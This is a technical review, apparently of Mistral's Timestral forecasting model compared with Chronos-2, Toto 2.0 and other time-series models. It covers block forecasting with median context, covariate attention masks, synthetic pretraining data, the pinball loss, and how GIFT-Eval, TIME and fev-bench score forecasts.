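Using the medians as context helps the central forecast. Li, Chen and colleagues (*Compose the Horizon*, 2026) trained small models that forecast in three blocks, then prevented the later blocks from using the earlier ones. The average error rose on all four datasets, by 1.1% to 80.2%. However, they tested only single-value forecasts, and using medians as context is much more of a problem for the forecast range.

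The second block's range assumes that the first block turned out exactly as its median predicted. Let $Y_1$ be the outcome of the first block and $Y_2$ a value in the second. The uncertainty about $Y_2$, measured by its variance, has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_2) = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y_2 \mid Y_1)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y_2 \mid Y_1]\big).$$

The first part is the uncertainty that would remain if the first block were known. The second part comes from not knowing the first block, and a forecast based only on that block's medians omits it.

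How much this matters depends on the series. Suppose a load drifts at random, and each step adds an independent change with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. After 1,024 steps the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ megawatts, so the 80% range should be about ±41 megawatts, and marginally wider at step 1,025. But an otherwise perfect forecaster that treats the medians for the first 1,024 steps as readings would give ±1.3 megawatts at step 1,025. By step 2,048 its range would be ±41 megawatts, when the correct one is ±58. If the load instead follows a fixed daily cycle with independent noise, the values in the first block barely help predict the second, so treating medians as readings makes almost no difference.

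Medians are also smoother than real readings, so a model that estimates the noise level from recent data could narrow its range even further. If a spare part sells on three days out of ten, the median is zero every day. After the first block, the context would end with 1,024 days without a sale, and the model might well forecast no further demand.

Other methods carry more of the uncertainty forward. A model can sample many possible futures and continue each one, but this takes much more computation. Moirai 2.0 uses less by continuing from each of nine quantiles separately, getting nine new quantiles from each, and reducing the 81 results to nine. When Liu and colleagues added this step, the error of the predicted distribution fell by 3.6% and that of the single-value forecast by 1.1%. This method also distorts the forecast, because a history in which every reading sits at its 0.9 quantile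 is unusual.

Toto 2.0 also continues from medians when it forecasts in blocks. Khwaja and colleagues found that its single-pass forecasts of artificial signals generally remained stable up to about 768 steps. They used blocks for tests of up to 8,192 steps. Even the largest Toto lost some of the pattern at 8,192 steps, where a well-fitted seasonal model would have continued it cleanly. They acknowledge that classical models widen their forecast ranges appropriately with the horizon if the formula suits the series, and that foundation models do not yet do this.

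Petralia and colleagues published no separate test of Timestral beyond 1,024 steps. An operator who needs a reliable range for the whole month could average the readings by the hour, so that 30 days become 720 steps and fit into one pass. The forecast would then miss any peaks shorter than an hour.

### The missing comparison with CPM

It isn't clear how much DHF contributes to Timestral's accuracy, because Petralia and colleagues did not train the same model with DHF and with CPM under equal conditions. Timestral also differs from TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 in its training data and other parts of its design, so its lead over them doesn't show how much DHF helps. In Mistral's own comparison, the bidirectional Falcon-2.0 slightly beats TimesFM-3, which uses CPM, on one of the two GIFT-Eval measures, so the choice of method alone doesn't determine the ranking.

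Tests of other models give only indirect evidence. The gain in *Forking-Sequences* came from training on many starting points, which CPM also provides. An experiment by Liu and colleagues is more relevant because it tested hiding context. When they hid half of the input patches at random during training, Moirai's errors rose by about 5% on both single-value and probabilistic forecasts. They kept the masking because it worked better once the model also predicted several patches at a time. But half is far more than the fifth that Toto 2.0 hides on average, and Moirai's masking was meant to make the model robust, not to train longer distances.

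Khwaja and colleagues' search for Toto's settings suggests that losing context does less harm. They tried different amounts of masking on a model with 10 million parameters and chose more than TiRex uses. If the lost context did serious damage, lighter masking should have performed better. But lighter masking under CPM also means less training in forecasting far ahead, so the search couldn't separate the two effects.

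Biswas and El Karoui (2026), in *Distillation of Synthetic Data for Time Series Foundation Models*, came closer to equal conditions. They trained Toto 2.0's architectures from scratch with CPM and ran further experiments with ordinary next-patch training. But they were testing a different way of calculating the training error and did not include DHF. Their main experiment used artificial series of only 512 steps and measured accuracy only on the next patch, where a method for forecasting further ahead helps least.

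A direct test would also need to match the models on either the number of training sequences or computation. DHF uses about twice the computation for the same number of sequences, so with equal computation CPM trains on about twice as many. This matters for Timestral because its pretraining data are entirely synthetic, and more sequences are relatively easy to generate. Keeping every patch in the context is most valuable when data are scarce.

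Besides adding context, DHF changes what each token does. Under CPM, the token for a visible patch must both pass that patch's content to later tokens and forecast the next patch. DHF uses a separate token for each task, which might help even if no patches were hidden. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one of the smaller models with DHF but hide from later blocks the patches that CPM would have hidden. If accuracy dropped to the level of CPM, the extra context would explain the gain.

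## Using related series and inputs known in advance

A shop's sales depend partly on footfall (the number of people who come in) and promotions. Suppose the manager has daily records for 1,024 days, nearly three years, and wants to forecast sales, the target, for the next 32 days. Footfall is a past-only covariate because its future values are unknown. The calendar of planned promotions is a known-future covariate.

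*ChronosX* (Pineda Arango, Mercado et al., 2025) says that promotions and holiday seasons heavily influence retail demand. It adds that most pretrained forecasters didn't readily use such inputs, called covariates, partly because they are often specific to one task. The developer can't fix the list of covariates in advance, since it might include promotions for a shop or maintenance schedules for a power station. A zero-shot model therefore has to infer from the context how each covariate relates to the target. TimesFM-3 accepts the same three kinds of series as Timestral, and Google Research gives past foot traffic as another example of a covariate.

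### Attention across series

Each of the shop's series has its own sequence of tokens. The 1,024 days make 32 patches, numbered 0 to 31, and the forecast covers patch 32. Attention over time works within one series. In every fourth block, Timestral adds a second kind of attention, in which a token draws on the tokens of other series at the same patch position. If $x_i^{(s)}$ is the token of series $s$ at patch $i$, the update, leaving out the gate, is

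$$x_i^{(s)} \leftarrow x_i^{(s)} + W_o \sum_{r \in A(s)} a_{sr}\, v_i^{(r)},$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of series that $s$ may attend to. The patch index $i$ is the same on both sides, so the sales token for patch 20 can draw directly on footfall in patch 20 but not in patch 19. Context tokens attend to context tokens in this step, and prediction tokens to prediction tokens.

Using a delayed relationship between series can therefore take two steps. If a rise in footfall in patch 19 tends to precede a rise in sales in patch 20, attention over time first has to carry information about the rise to the footfall token for patch 20. Attention across series can then carry it to sales. The network has to learn both steps. Stein found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto consistently underuse leading indicators of this kind in real sensor data.

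Separating the two kinds of attention saves computation. With $N$ series of $M$ patches each, attention between all tokens would compare $(NM)^2$ pairs, while the separate steps compare $NM^2 + MN^2$. For the shop, that is 3,360 pairs instead of 9,216. For 32 sensors with 64 patches each, it is about 197,000 instead of 4.2 million. Timestral also computes the $MN^2$ part in only a quarter of its blocks, which is six blocks in the largest model and two in the smallest.

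The sum in the formula doesn't depend on the order of the series, and Timestral adds no position information to the tokens in this step, so the manager can list footfall and promotions in either order and get the same forecast. The tokens also don't carry a label for their role. The role determines only which tokens a series can attend to and how Timestral scales its values.

### Which series can attend to which

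Petralia and colleagues let information flow in only one direction between targets and covariates. Each row of the table shows what information the tokens of one series can use.

| Tokens of | Sales | Footfall | Promotions | Attention over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (target) | yes | yes | yes | past only |
| Footfall (past-only) | no | yes | yes | past only |
| Promotions (known-future) | no | no | yes | whole window, including the horizon |

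If the shop had several targets, such as bread sales and milk sales, they would all attend to each other. The "yes" for footfall and promotions is an inference, because the only restriction Petralia and colleagues state for past-only covariates is that they cannot attend to targets.

Only promotions have context tokens in the horizon, because only their values are known there. All three series have prediction tokens for patch 32, but Timestral turns only those for sales into a forecast. The promotion plan evidently reaches that forecast through the promotions prediction token, which can take in the planned values and pass them to the sales token beside it.

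Promotions tokens attend both forwards and backwards in time because a future promotion can affect earlier sales. For example, customers who expect a discount next week may put off buying this week. A longer forecast horizon can therefore change the forecast for tomorrow, because it adds more of the promotion calendar to the input.

Timestral scales sales and footfall patch by patch, as it does the substation's load, but it scales a known-future covariate, such as the size of the discount, using the mean and standard deviation of the whole window. This leaks no information because all the covariate's values are known in advance.

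Timestral leaves yes-or-no covariates, such as a holiday flag, as zeros and ones. Scaling them causally would make their values drift. If a share $p$ of the days so far had a promotion, a promotion day would standardise to

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

After standardization, a promotion day's indicator would be 9.9 if one day in 100 had a promotion and 3 if one in ten did. The same event would enter the network as different numbers, and before the first promotion the standard deviation would be zero.

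### How future sales could leak into their own forecast

The rule that promotions can't attend to sales may look odd, since past sales are no secret. But DHF keeps the whole series in the network during training, including the sales that the model is supposed to forecast. Suppose one forecast block covers patches 20 and 21. The forecast of patch 21 may use sales up to patch 19. The actual sales of patch 21 are also present, as context for later blocks. If promotions could attend to sales, those figures could reach the forecast in four steps:

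1. Attention across series carries information about sales in patch 21 into the promotions token for patch 21.
2. Attention over time carries it back to the promotions token for patch 19, because promotions tokens attend to the whole window.
3. The next attention across series carries it into the sales token for patch 19.
4. The prediction token for patch 21 attends to that sales token, as DHF allows, and receives the figures it has to forecast.

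The model would learn to rely on this route, which carries nothing in live use.

Blocking any one of the four steps would prevent this leak. Timestral blocks step 1 because the other three are useful. Step 2 is needed for a planned promotion to influence the weeks before it, step 3 is how covariates inform the sales tokens, and step 4 is ordinary use of the past. Timestral also stops promotions from attending to footfall, since future footfall is also unknown and could leak in the same way.

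Chronos-2 doesn't need this one-way rule because it encodes each context separately, with no later target values in the input. The rule is therefore one drawback of training on many starting points in one pass.

### When sales affect the covariate

With these masks, the network treats each covariate as exogenous, meaning that sales have no effect on it. Footfall tokens could have been allowed to attend to sales, because they attend only to the past and so couldn't pass future sales to earlier time steps.

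The choice can make the sales forecast less accurate if sales do affect footfall. When a shop runs out of popular goods, for example, fewer people may come the following month. The footfall tokens can't reflect this effect, so the sales tokens have to capture it on their own. They can attend to both histories, so the loss of accuracy may well be small. The manager could also remove the restriction by declaring footfall a second target and ignoring its forecast, since targets can attend to each other and Timestral scales them in the same way as past-only covariates.

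That doesn't work for prices, because a target can't have known future values. Yet shops often set prices in response to demand. Suppose a shop sells 100 units in a normal week and 60 in a slow one, a discount adds 20, and the manager discounts only in slow weeks. The shop then sells 80 units in weeks with a discount and 100 in weeks without. From these records, a model could easily estimate that discounts lower sales.

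A forecast of 80 units for a discount week is correct as long as the manager discounts only when expecting a slow week. The discount is even useful to the model, because it signals that expectation. But if the manager enters a discount for a normal week to see its effect, the right answer is 120, and the model may still forecast about 80. Letting prices attend to sales wouldn't fix this, because the records contain no discounts in normal weeks. To estimate the effect of a discount, the manager would need to vary prices for reasons unrelated to demand, at least for a while.

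### Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0

Timestral, Chronos-2 and Toto 2.0 all link series at the same patch position, but at different points in the network. Chronos-2 has both attention over time and attention across series (which its developers call group attention) in every block. Toto 2.0 has only one layer of attention across series, which replaces attention over time in the final block.

The order matters because some forecasts need attention across series before attention over time. To forecast sales for a planned half-price week, a good forecaster would check what sales did in earlier half-price weeks. In Timestral, attention across series can add information about promotions to the sales tokens, both for past patches and for the patch to be forecast. Attention over time in the next block can then match the planned promotion with a similar one from last year and use the sales from that promotion.

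Toto 2.0 can't do this in the same order because it has no attention over time after its cross-series layer. It processes each series separately through almost the whole network. The last block can adjust the sales forecast using what the network has found in footfall, but it can't then search the sales history for months with similar footfall.

Benchmark scores loosely fit this explanation. Petralia and colleagues report that the largest Toto 2.0 has slightly lower errors than Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval and on TIME, another public benchmark. Chronos-2 leads by about three points of skill score on fev-bench, where most tasks involve more than one series, but the two models also differ in their training data. Petralia and colleagues published no test of how often Timestral should use attention across series, so using it in one block in four may be a compromise with speed or simply a setting that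 worked.

### Making covariate tasks out of ordinary data

To learn to use covariates, a model needs training examples that contain them. Many datasets contain several related series but do not specify which is the target. Timestral's training takes a random subset of these multivariate examples and treats some series in each as past-only or known-future covariates, leaving the rest as targets. Only targets count towards the training error, so the model learns to use a covariate only to the extent that it improves the targets' forecasts.

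One example can supply many tasks this way. With $n$ series, three possible roles and at least one target, the number of ways to assign the roles is

$$3^n - 2^n.$$

The shop's three series give 19 tasks. In one, the model forecasts sales from past footfall and planned promotions. In another, it forecasts footfall using future sales as a known input. A manager wouldn't need this forecast, but the task is still useful for training because the model learns to find a relationship in the context and apply it to known values in the horizon.

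*Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting with Covariates via In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces another way to pretrain with covariates, called Informative Covariate Augmentation. It reports that COSMIC, a model trained with this method, uses covariates effectively in zero-shot forecasts.

When training randomly assigns a series the role of known-future covariate, the model sees that series' actual future values. In real use, plans change and weather forecasts can be wrong. Petralia and colleagues don't mention adding errors to known-future values in training, so the model may have learned to rely on them too much.

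### Days of the week and other categories

Some covariates are categories, such as the day of the week. Numbering the days from 1 to 7 would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of a scale, although they are neighbours. According to Mistral's announcement, Timestral avoids this problem by directly accepting categorical inputs, such as the day of the week or the state of a machine.

The technical report describes no such encoding and states only that yes-or-no covariates stay as zeros and ones. A category would fit this design if the user, or the software around the model, first split it into separate flags. Day of the week, for example, would become one series that is 1 on Mondays and 0 otherwise, another for Tuesdays, and so on. Since Timestral ignores the order of the series, the flags wouldn't imply an order among the days. They would, however, add seven series to process, which slows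 the forecast.

The flags could be useful for the shop because a 32-day patch is not a whole number of weeks, so Saturdays fall at different positions from one patch to the next.

### A weather forecast is known in advance, but the weather is not

Mistral also lists weather forecasts among the inputs known in advance. If the shop sells ice cream, the manager might add temperature as a known-future covariate and use a backtest to check whether this improves the forecasts. A backtest runs the model on past dates, using only the information available at the time, and compares its forecasts with what happened.

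Measured temperatures are the easiest to find for a past week, but using them in a backtest is a mistake, because on Monday the manager would have had only a forecast of Saturday's temperature. Nakamura (2026), in *TimesFM-3 turns the forecast cutoff into an API boundary*, describes a subtler version of this mistake. A table with a weather column recorded the time each value referred to, but not when the forecaster issued it. A backtest for the previous Monday could then use a later, corrected forecast, which would improve the score without making the model any better. Nakamura recommends storing both times.

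The effect can be large. Suppose each extra degree sells five more ice creams, Monday's forecast for Saturday is typically off by three degrees, and everything else that the model can't predict adds an error of 20 ice creams. If the two sources of error are independent, the typical error in live use is

$$\sqrt{20^2 + (5 \times 3)^2} = 25.$$

A backtest with measured temperatures would show 20. An 80% range based on that figure would contain the outcome only about 69% of the time.

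The manager should therefore use archived weather forecasts in the backtest, each as it stood on the day of the sales forecast. Using them in the context probably helps too. If the context contains only measured temperatures, the model can infer how closely sales follow the weather, but not how closely they follow a five-day forecast. Measured temperatures can still be included as a separate past-only covariate.

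Promotion calendars need the same care. A calendar downloaded today includes promotions that the manager added at short notice because sales were slow, so using it in a backtest gives the model information about the sales it has to forecast. Timestral's masks can't prevent this leak, because the information is already in the promotions series when that series enters the network.

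## Training on synthetic data first, then on real data

Petralia and colleagues trained all four Timestral models in the same two stages. Pretraining used only synthetic series, which a computer program generates from randomly chosen formulas, and the context was 8,192 time steps long. Post-training used a mixture of real and synthetic series with a context of 32,768 time steps, and ran for far fewer training steps.

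The longer context matters for slow cycles. In hourly data, 8,192 steps cover 341 days, so no pretraining sequence contains a full year, while 32,768 steps cover 3.7 years. But a sequence four times as long has about 16 times as many attention pairs, so it makes sense to use long sequences only in a short final stage. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 in a similar way, with 2 million parameter updates at up to 2,048 steps of context and then 100,000 at up to 8,192. The second stage raised its skill score on GIFT-Eval by 1.3 points for probabilistic forecasts and 2.1 for single-value forecasts, mainly through gains on data recorded every minute or every five minutes. On fev-bench the gains were under half a point.

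Timestral's second stage also introduced real data, so its effect could come from either change. Petralia and colleagues published no model scores from before post-training.

Developers turned to synthetic data partly because public time series are scarce compared with text, as Biswas and El Karoui note. Series with useful covariates are scarcer still. Synthetic series also can't contain a benchmark's test data, although the real series used in post-training could.

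### What the generators produce

Timestral's synthetic series combine trends, seasonal patterns and noise at different time resolutions. Some contain level shifts, short-lived events or regime changes, in which the series starts to follow a different rule. Others consist of counts, such as daily sales of a spare part. Petralia and colleagues put a significant part of their effort into the programs that generate these series, but the technical report doesn't give the formulas or settings.

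KernelSynth, which Amazon's researchers built for the first Chronos, draws random curves from a Gaussian process. A formula called a kernel sets how similar the values at any two times tend to be. A periodic kernel makes values one period apart similar, and a linear kernel produces a trend. KernelSynth picks several kernels at random and adds or multiplies them, which might give a weekly cycle that grows over time.

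Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *TempoPFN*, describe a forecasting model trained entirely on the output of ten generators. Some produce steps, sawtooth ramps or spikes, and one group borrows methods from audio synthesis. The most elaborate generator simulates

$$dy_t = \theta\,(\mu - y_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

in which the series is pulled towards a mean $\mu$ at speed $\theta$ while random shocks of size $\sigma$ push it away. A hidden switch flips between two regimes at random times and can change all three parameters at once. A series can therefore be calm for months and then turn erratic around a new level.

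### Building one synthetic series

The following series is an illustration, not an example from Timestral's corpus. Suppose the program draws these components at random:

1. A trend that starts at 50 and rises by 0.02 per step.
2. A cycle of seven steps with an amplitude of 10.
3. A level shift of +20 from step 600 onwards.
4. An event at step 700 that adds 30 and then halves with every step.
5. A regime change at step 900, after which the cycle's amplitude is only 3.

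The sum of these components is the expected value at each step. The program turns it into a count by drawing a whole number from a Poisson distribution with that mean. The draw also adds noise, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the mean, or 8 when the mean is 64.

| Step | Trend | Cycle | Shift | Event | Expected value | Count drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60.0 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 64.3 | 61 |
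| 650 | 63.0 | −7.8 | 20 | 0 | 75.2 | 79 |
| 700 | 64.0 | 0.0 | 20 | 30 | 114.0 | 118 |
| 701 | 64.0 | 7.8 | 20 | 15 | 106.8 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 70.0 | −2.3 | 20 | 0 | 87.7 | 92 |

The network receives only the last column. It has to forecast later counts from earlier ones without knowing which components the program used.

The program can then link other series to this one. A linear link with a delay might be $x_t = 0.5\,y_{t-2}$ plus some noise, where $y$ is the series in the table. A nonlinear link might be $w_t = \min(y_t, 90)$, as when a machine can process at most 90 orders a day. If training makes $x$ the target and $y$ a past-only covariate, the count of 118 at step 700 implies a value of about 59 for $x$ at step 702, compared with about 42 without the event. A network that learns the link can forecast that jump two steps ahead.

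Petralia and colleagues draw on several published methods for creating such links. One, *CauKer*, combines Gaussian-process kernels with structural causal models, random diagrams of which series drive which others. Ansari and colleagues tested the two main kinds of link by leaving each out of Chronos-2's training. Leaving out links within the same time step lowered the probabilistic skill score on fev-bench by 2.0 points, and leaving out delayed links lowered it by 1.0. They attribute the difference to the benchmark's many tasks with known-future covariates, which usually affect the target immediately.

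### Why invented data can teach forecasting

The synthetic series have the same kinds of components as the load of a real substation, such as a trend, cycles, occasional shifts and noise. A network trained on millions of combinations of these components can learn to recognise them in the context and continue them. This approach is based on the theory of prior-data fitted networks, which train on datasets drawn from a prior. Here, the generators define the prior, which is a probability distribution over the processes that might have produced the data.

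Let $f$ be one such process, for example a particular trend, cycle and noise level. The ideal forecast is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid y_{1:T}) = \int p(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid y_{1:T}, f)\; p(f \mid y_{1:T})\; df.$$

The forecast is an average of the forecasts from every process that the generators could produce, weighted by how plausible each process is given the context. By Bayes' rule, this plausibility is proportional to $p(y_{1:T} \mid f)\,p(f)$, so a process gets more weight the better it fits the context and the more common it is in the training data.

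The training data contains many similar contexts that came from different processes and therefore continued differently. The forecast that does best across all of them is the weighted average in the formula, so training pushes the network towards it. The network can then approximate this average for a new series in one pass, without ever computing the integral.

Suppose a series has hovered around 100, but its last few readings are around 120. This could be a lasting level shift or a temporary event that is about to end. If both explain the context equally well, the forecast depends on how common each is in the training data. Say three quarters of such jumps last and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The ideal median is then about 119, while the 0.1 quantile is about 99, because there is a 25% chance that the series drops back. If only a quarter of the jumps last, the median falls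 to about 101, even though the context is the same.

A developer who generates synthetic data has to guess such proportions. Real series can correct these guesses, which is a good reason to include real data in post-training. In the theory, real series are draws from unknown processes, so adding them changes the prior. If a pattern appears in neither the synthetic nor the real data, the prior gives it no weight, and a longer context can't make up for that. A trained network may still generalise somewhat further than the theory implies.

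### Too much noise or too little

Petralia and colleagues point out that a prior with too much unpredictable variation widens the forecast range even for regular series, while one with too little makes the model overconfident.

A simple Bayesian estimate shows the size of the effect. Suppose the context has $n$ readings that scatter around a known pattern with standard deviation $s$. The training data suggest a typical scatter of $s_0$, and this expectation carries as much weight as $n_0$ readings. The estimated variance is then roughly

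$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n_0 s_0^2 + n s^2}{n_0 + n}.$$

With $n = n_0 = 32$ and a true scatter of 5, three different priors give these results:

| Typical scatter in training | Estimated scatter | 80% range | Outcomes inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (too noisy) | 11.2 | ±14.3 | 99.6% |
| 5 (correct) | 5.0 | ±6.4 | 80% |
| 1 (too tame) | 3.6 | ±4.6 | 64% |

With the noisy prior, the grid operator would pay for reserve that is almost never needed, while with the tame one, demand would fall outside the range on more than a third of evenings instead of a fifth. A longer context reduces the problem, so the choice of training data matters most for series with little history. With 1,000 readings, the ranges are ±7.2 and ±6.3, both close to the correct ±6.4.

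### The pinball loss

To learn quantiles, the network needs an error measure that is lowest when each quantile is correct. Timestral uses the pinball loss. For an outcome $y$ and a forecast $\hat q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, it is

$$\rho_\tau(e) = \max\big(\tau e,\ (\tau - 1)e\big), \qquad e = y - \hat q.$$

Suppose the outcome is 100. At the 0.9 quantile, a forecast of 90 gives $e = 10$ and a loss of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, while a forecast of 110 gives $e = -10$ and a loss of $-0.1 \times -10 = 1$. Forecasting too low therefore produces nine times the loss of forecasting too high by the same amount, which matches the ratio of shortage costs to idle capacity costs in the grid operator's example. At the 0.5 quantile, both errors would produce a loss of 5.

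Raising the forecast slightly adds $1-\tau$ per unit to the loss when the outcome is below it and saves $\tau$ per unit when the outcome is above it. On average, the loss changes by

$$(1-\tau)\,P(y < \hat q) - \tau\,P(y > \hat q) = P(y < \hat q) - \tau$$

per unit. As long as the outcome falls below the forecast less often than it should, raising the forecast reduces the loss. The minimum is where $P(y < \hat q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the quantile. Combined with the theory above, this means that Timestral learns the quantiles of the posterior predictive distribution. Training averages the loss equally over all 21 quantile levels and all scored steps, on the rescaled values, so that series with large numbers don't dominate.

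Khwaja and colleagues note that the slope of the quantile loss, which determines how strongly the loss pushes a forecast up or down, depends only on whether the outcome is above or below the forecast. With squared error, a miss ten times as large has ten times the slope. Partly for this reason, they chose a different optimiser (the algorithm that turns these slopes into parameter updates) for Toto 2.0. Petralia and colleagues don't say which optimiser they used.

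Synthetic data could make this training more efficient. A real series has only one future, but a generator can often supply the probability of every possible future. Biswas and El Karoui use these probabilities to calculate the average loss over infinitely many continuations, which makes each update less dependent on chance. Petralia and colleagues don't report using this method.

### From a tenth to the whole corpus

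The share of synthetic data in pretraining has generally grown:

| Model | Year | Synthetic share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 2024 | 10% |
| TimesFM | 2024 | 20% |
| TiRex | 2025 | about a third |
| TempoPFN | 2025 | 100% |
| Toto 2.0 | 2026 | 57.5% |
| HART | 2026 | about half |
| Timestral | 2026 | 100% in pretraining, undisclosed in post-training |

The rest of Toto 2.0's pretraining data came from Datadog's monitoring of its own systems. Khwaja and colleagues left out public datasets because the best mixtures in their tests on a small model contained none. *HART* used 43.7 million real series and 43 million synthetic ones, so not all developers have moved towards purely synthetic data.

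Some earlier models were also trained on synthetic data alone, including ForecastPFN (2023) and a small variant in *Chronos* (2024) that used only KernelSynth. More recently, these models have become competitive. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026), models trained on a simulator called SarSim0 had the best probabilistic score on GIFT-Eval in four of the six fields outside economics and finance, ahead of models trained on real data such as the first Chronos. The choice of generator matters, since a PatchTST trained on KernelSynth did worse than one trained on SarSim0.

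### Chronos-2 without real data

The closest test of Timestral's approach comes from Ansari and colleagues, who trained versions of Chronos-2 on real data only, on synthetic data only, and on both. These are their skill scores in percent after the first training stage:

| Training data | GIFT-Eval, probabilistic | GIFT-Eval, single-value | fev-bench, probabilistic | fev-bench, single-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
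| Real and synthetic | 50.1 | 28.1 | 46.9 | 35.2 |
| Synthetic only | 49.1 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 32.9 |
| Real only | 48.4 | 25.8 | 41.9 | 28.9 |

The synthetic-only version beat the real-only one on every measure. The comparison on fev-bench is not quite fair, because all of Chronos-2's multivariate training data are synthetic. The real-only version was therefore not trained to use related series, which most of the benchmark's tasks contain. On GIFT-Eval, where most tasks have a single series, the two were nearly tied on single-value forecasts.

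Leaving out real data lowered scores by 1.0 to 2.3 points. That is small compared with the gap to the seasonal naive forecast, but large enough to change a model's place on a leaderboard. The results support Mistral's decisions to pretrain on synthetic data and to add real data. They don't show whether adding real data at the end works better than mixing it in from the start, as Ansari and colleagues did.

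The result may not carry over to other architectures. In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Chronos-T5-Mini and Moirai-Small, from scratch on 11 generators separately, using a million series of 1,024 steps from each. Chronos-T5-Mini's probabilistic error was 2.1 times as high with the worst generator as with the best. A generator based on exponential smoothing ranked second for Moirai-Small but last for Chronos-T5-Mini. An equal mixture of all 11 matched or beat the best single generator, which supports using a varied corpus like Timestral's.

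Nagpal and colleagues also varied the share of real data. The scores below are probabilistic errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better:

| Training data | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| 75% real | 0.685 | 0.794 |
| 50% real | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| 25% real | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| Synthetic only | 0.733 | 0.899 |

Moirai-Small did better with synthetic data alone than with real data alone, while Chronos-T5-Mini did clearly better with real data alone. Both models are small and had short training runs, so the best proportions of synthetic and real data for Timestral could be quite different. *SynForecast* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear when synthetic pretraining helps on a new dataset, and calls for experiments that change one factor at a time.

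### What Mistral has not disclosed

Petralia and colleagues explain the purpose of each training stage but leave out most of the details needed to repeat it. Ansari and colleagues disclose much more about Chronos-2:

| | Timestral | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real datasets | not named | 23 listed by name |
| Size of the corpus | not given | about 50 million real and 22 million synthetic series, plus 10 million long synthetic series for the second stage |
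| Length of training | second stage "substantially fewer steps" | 2 million updates, then 100,000 |
| Hardware | not given | four A100 graphics processors |
| Tests of the data mix | none published | four alternative mixes |

The proportions of real and synthetic data in Timestral's post-training are also missing. Other researchers therefore can't retrain the models or work out what each part of the data contributes. An operator can't check whether the real data included electricity loads. Knowing this would help them judge how far good results on other electricity data are due to training on similar data.

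Without those tests, it is also unclear how much of Timestral's accuracy comes from its data. Moroshan and colleagues, who published their generators and training code, replaced TempoPFN's network with a different one and concluded that the synthetic data were the main source of TempoPFN's accuracy. Researchers could run a similar test by training Timestral's smallest architecture on data from TempoPFN's generators. If it still beat other models trained on the same data, its design would account for much of its accuracy.

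## What GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench measure

Mistral claims to have the most accurate forecasting model, based on three public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. Each has about a hundred tasks. A task is a dataset with a fixed forecast horizon, such as forecasting hourly electricity demand 48 hours ahead. The benchmarks give each model two main scores, one for its single-value forecasts and one for its predicted ranges.

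### Scoring a single value

All three benchmarks score single-value forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). For one series with $T$ past values, a season of $m$ steps and a horizon of $H$ steps, it is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} \frac{|y_t - \hat y_t|}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|.$$

The divisor $a$ is the average error that seasonal naive forecasting would have made on the past values. If a city's electricity demand differs on average by 40 megawatts from demand at the same hour a day earlier, and a forecast misses by 30 megawatts on average, its MASE is 0.75. Dividing by $a$ puts errors in megawatts and errors in website requests on a common scale.

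A model can have a MASE below 1 and still do worse than seasonal naive on the days it forecast, because $a$ is calculated from earlier data. In a calm week, seasonal naive might miss by only 20 megawatts and have a MASE of 0.5. The benchmarks therefore also run seasonal naive on every task and divide the model's error by seasonal naive's. Here the ratio is 1.5, so the model did worse than seasonal naive.

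GIFT-Eval originally used the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual value. This measure is undefined when the actual value is zero, as it often is for a spare part that sells on three days out of ten. MASE has a similar problem only if the series hardly ever changes from one season to the next, so that $a$ is close to zero.

### Scoring a range

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a whole predicted distribution with the outcome. If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $q_\tau$ is the predicted quantile at level $\tau$, then

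$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \geq y]\big)^2\,dz = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau(y - q_\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $\rho_\tau$ is the pinball loss that also trains Timestral. GIFT-Eval approximates the second integral by averaging over nine levels, 0.1 to 0.9. It adds up the losses of all series in a task and divides by the total size of the actual values:

$$\text{WQL} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{\tau} \frac{2\sum_t \rho_\tau(y_t - \hat q_{\tau,t})}{\sum_t |y_t|}.$$

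The abbreviation stands for weighted quantile loss, the name in Mistral's announcement. The technical report and the leaderboards call the same number CRPS.

Suppose the outcome is 100 and two models both have a median of 90. One puts all nine quantiles at 90, and its average loss is 10, the same as its absolute error. The other spreads them out at 74, 80, 84, 87, 90, 93, 96, 100 and 106, and its average loss is 6.5. If the outcome had been 90, the first model's loss would have been 0 and the second's 2.9. A model therefore does best on average if its quantiles are spread as widely as its real uncertainty.

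Timestral predicts 21 quantiles, but the nine levels in this score leave out the other 12, including extremes such as 0.95 and 0.99. An operator planning for a one-in-a-hundred evening therefore can't tell from GIFT-Eval how accurate the 0.99 forecast is. The score also doesn't directly show how often outcomes fell inside the 80% range.

The measure on fev-bench is the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which uses the same nine levels but divides each series's loss by its own $a$, as MASE does:

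$$\text{SQL} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t}\sum_{\tau} \frac{2\,\rho_\tau(y_t - \hat q_{\tau,t})}{a}.$$

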